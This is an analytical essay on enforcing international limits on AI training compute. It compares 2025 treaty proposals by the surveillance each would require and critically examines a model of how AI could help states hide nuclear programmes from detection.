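Deterrence works best on people who expect to be identified and have a lot to lose. A government has territory and a population to protect, and a hidden uranium plant is hard to blame on anyone else. A lone biological attacker may expect to get away with it. The FBI spent seven years on the anthrax letters and never brought its suspect to trial. Bostrom adds that even certain capture would not deter someone willing to die. The threat of punishment also would not deter a government from secret AI training if it thought nobody would find the chips.

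### From national sites to individuals

As a project shrinks, monitors have to look more closely at more people's affairs, in several steps that end with universal surveillance. Four 2025 proposals for AI treaties or rules show how quickly this happens. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposals' limits on training compute. The last column of the table gives the number of H100-equivalents that would reach each limit in 100 days, running at 6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (30% of peak).

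| Step | What monitors have to observe | AI rule that implies it | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sites | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment | Ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP | 190,000 |
| Firms | Chip sales, cloud bookings, customs and bank records | Licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,900 |
| Buildings | Electricity use and deliveries, followed by inspections | Ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,900 |
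| Rooms | The equipment in each room and its use | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | 190 |
| Devices | The location and work of each server | Ban on further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | 19 |
| Individuals | What people do, read and type | None of the four | One laptop |

The limit of 10²⁵ FLOP appears twice because how far monitoring must reach depends on whether the owner cooperates. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence at that level, and a company that applies for one will open its records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above it. To catch a violator, monitors would have to find a cluster drawing about two megawatts, which could be in an ordinary commercial building.

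*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and also limit how fast a cluster may be. *Keep the Future Human* sets the maximum at 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that speed would need nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* sets its maximum at a tenth of that speed, so its largest legal cluster would need more than ten years. The speed limit would therefore stop such a run long before the limit on total compute did. To enforce it, monitors would have to find illegal clusters of little more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody has shown that satellite searches work at that size.

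*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the strictest of the four and contains the bans at 10²⁴ and 10²³ FLOP. It would also require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP, which two H100-equivalents could reach in 100 days. Owners would have to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers. Honest owners could easily comply, but enforcement would require finding unregistered clusters as small as a wardrobe.

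To find a secret centrifuge plant, monitors have to check individual buildings. For biological work, they may have to check even individual rooms where someone grows a microbe, and sometimes the person doing it. A rule meant to cover a fixed AI capability would move down the table each year as training a system with that capability took less compute.

### Which kind of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold, in FLOP or a similar measure, at which the policy stops working. They divide enforcement of a chip agreement into three tasks: supervising chips at known sites, bringing new chips to those sites, and finding chips that are elsewhere.

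There is no obvious project size below which supervision stops working. Inspectors monitor each chip separately, so lowering the threshold doesn't make any one chip harder to monitor, but it does bring in more owners and raise the cost. If inspectors still can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can cut its power.

Tracking new chips also still works well as projects shrink, because it starts at the factory, whatever the size of the cluster the chips will join. Koopmanschap and Barten find no particular size at which it fails.

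Searching for hidden chips is the first method to fail as projects shrink, because it already cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of the training limits in the table, only 10²⁷ FLOP requires a cluster above that range, and only if the owner wants to finish quickly. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach that limit in a little over five years. Enforcing the lower limits therefore depends on tracking new chips, honest declarations when the agreement starts, and insiders who are willing to talk.

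The proposals do too little to address this weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found more measures for supervising known chips than for finding hidden ones. By their count, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human* include no method of finding hidden chips, although both would ban training above a set limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only what is technically possible. They don't consider whether governments would accept the inspections, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after inspectors caught a violator. Any of these could cause a technically sound agreement to fail. They also don't want all research to go into detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other two jobs.

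### A model of hiding against detection

AI might also make nuclear projects easier to hide, for example by replacing some of the specialists they need. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race. P is a score for the tools that help a state build a bomb in secret, and D is a score for the tools that help others detect it. The gap between them is the "Relative Advantage Index":

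RAI = P − D

Today's scores are 20 for P and 50 for D, which reflect a common view that detection is ahead. P grows quickly at first and then levels off towards 120. D rises in two jumps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. The gap sets the chance of detecting a secret programme:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

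The chance falls sharply, from 98% when detection is ten points ahead to 12% when it is ten points behind. Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. In some versions, the rate rises to as much as four times that when hiding becomes much easier.

The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. "Early investment" means three larger jumps in detection, after one, three and six years, which raise D to 82. The crossing times follow from the model's formula for P.

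| P first doubles in about | P overtakes D after | Usual detection | Early investment | Usual detection, with more attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% |

After P overtakes D, detection soon falls to its minimum of 10%. With a constant rate of attempts, the expected number of undetected programmes is then roughly 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for each remaining year. In the first row, 3.7 years remain, so the expected number is 0.17, which gives the 16% chance in the table. The result therefore depends almost entirely on when the curves cross, which depends on scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose.

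Their choices also ensure that hiding eventually succeeds, because P can approach 120 while D never exceeds 82. Early investment seems to remove almost all the risk in the first row. It provides a valuable delay, but by the model's formula P would still overtake D about four months after the ten years end.

The fastest growth rate is based on recent AI progress, so using it here assumes that better AI makes a nuclear programme correspondingly easier to hide. AI might well help a team design centrifuges, but the team would still need uranium and somewhere to enrich it. Allison and Herzog cap P to allow for such physical limits, but they set the cap at more than twice the level that detection normally reaches.

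There is slightly more evidence for the rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives about 0.05 programmes a year in total. As a check, they count four programmes that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began earlier gives about 0.06 a year, close to their assumption. But this counts only known programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

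They acknowledge that no precedent supports the assumed increase in attempts when hiding becomes easy, yet this increase accounts for most of the 76% in the table. In their tests, the results were most sensitive to the size of the increase and to the minimum chance of detection. They write that raising that minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a cut of only about 6%.

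Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. They argue that when hiding tools improve quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade. In the fastest case, they think governments would gain more by restricting the tools, or by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, than by investing in detection.
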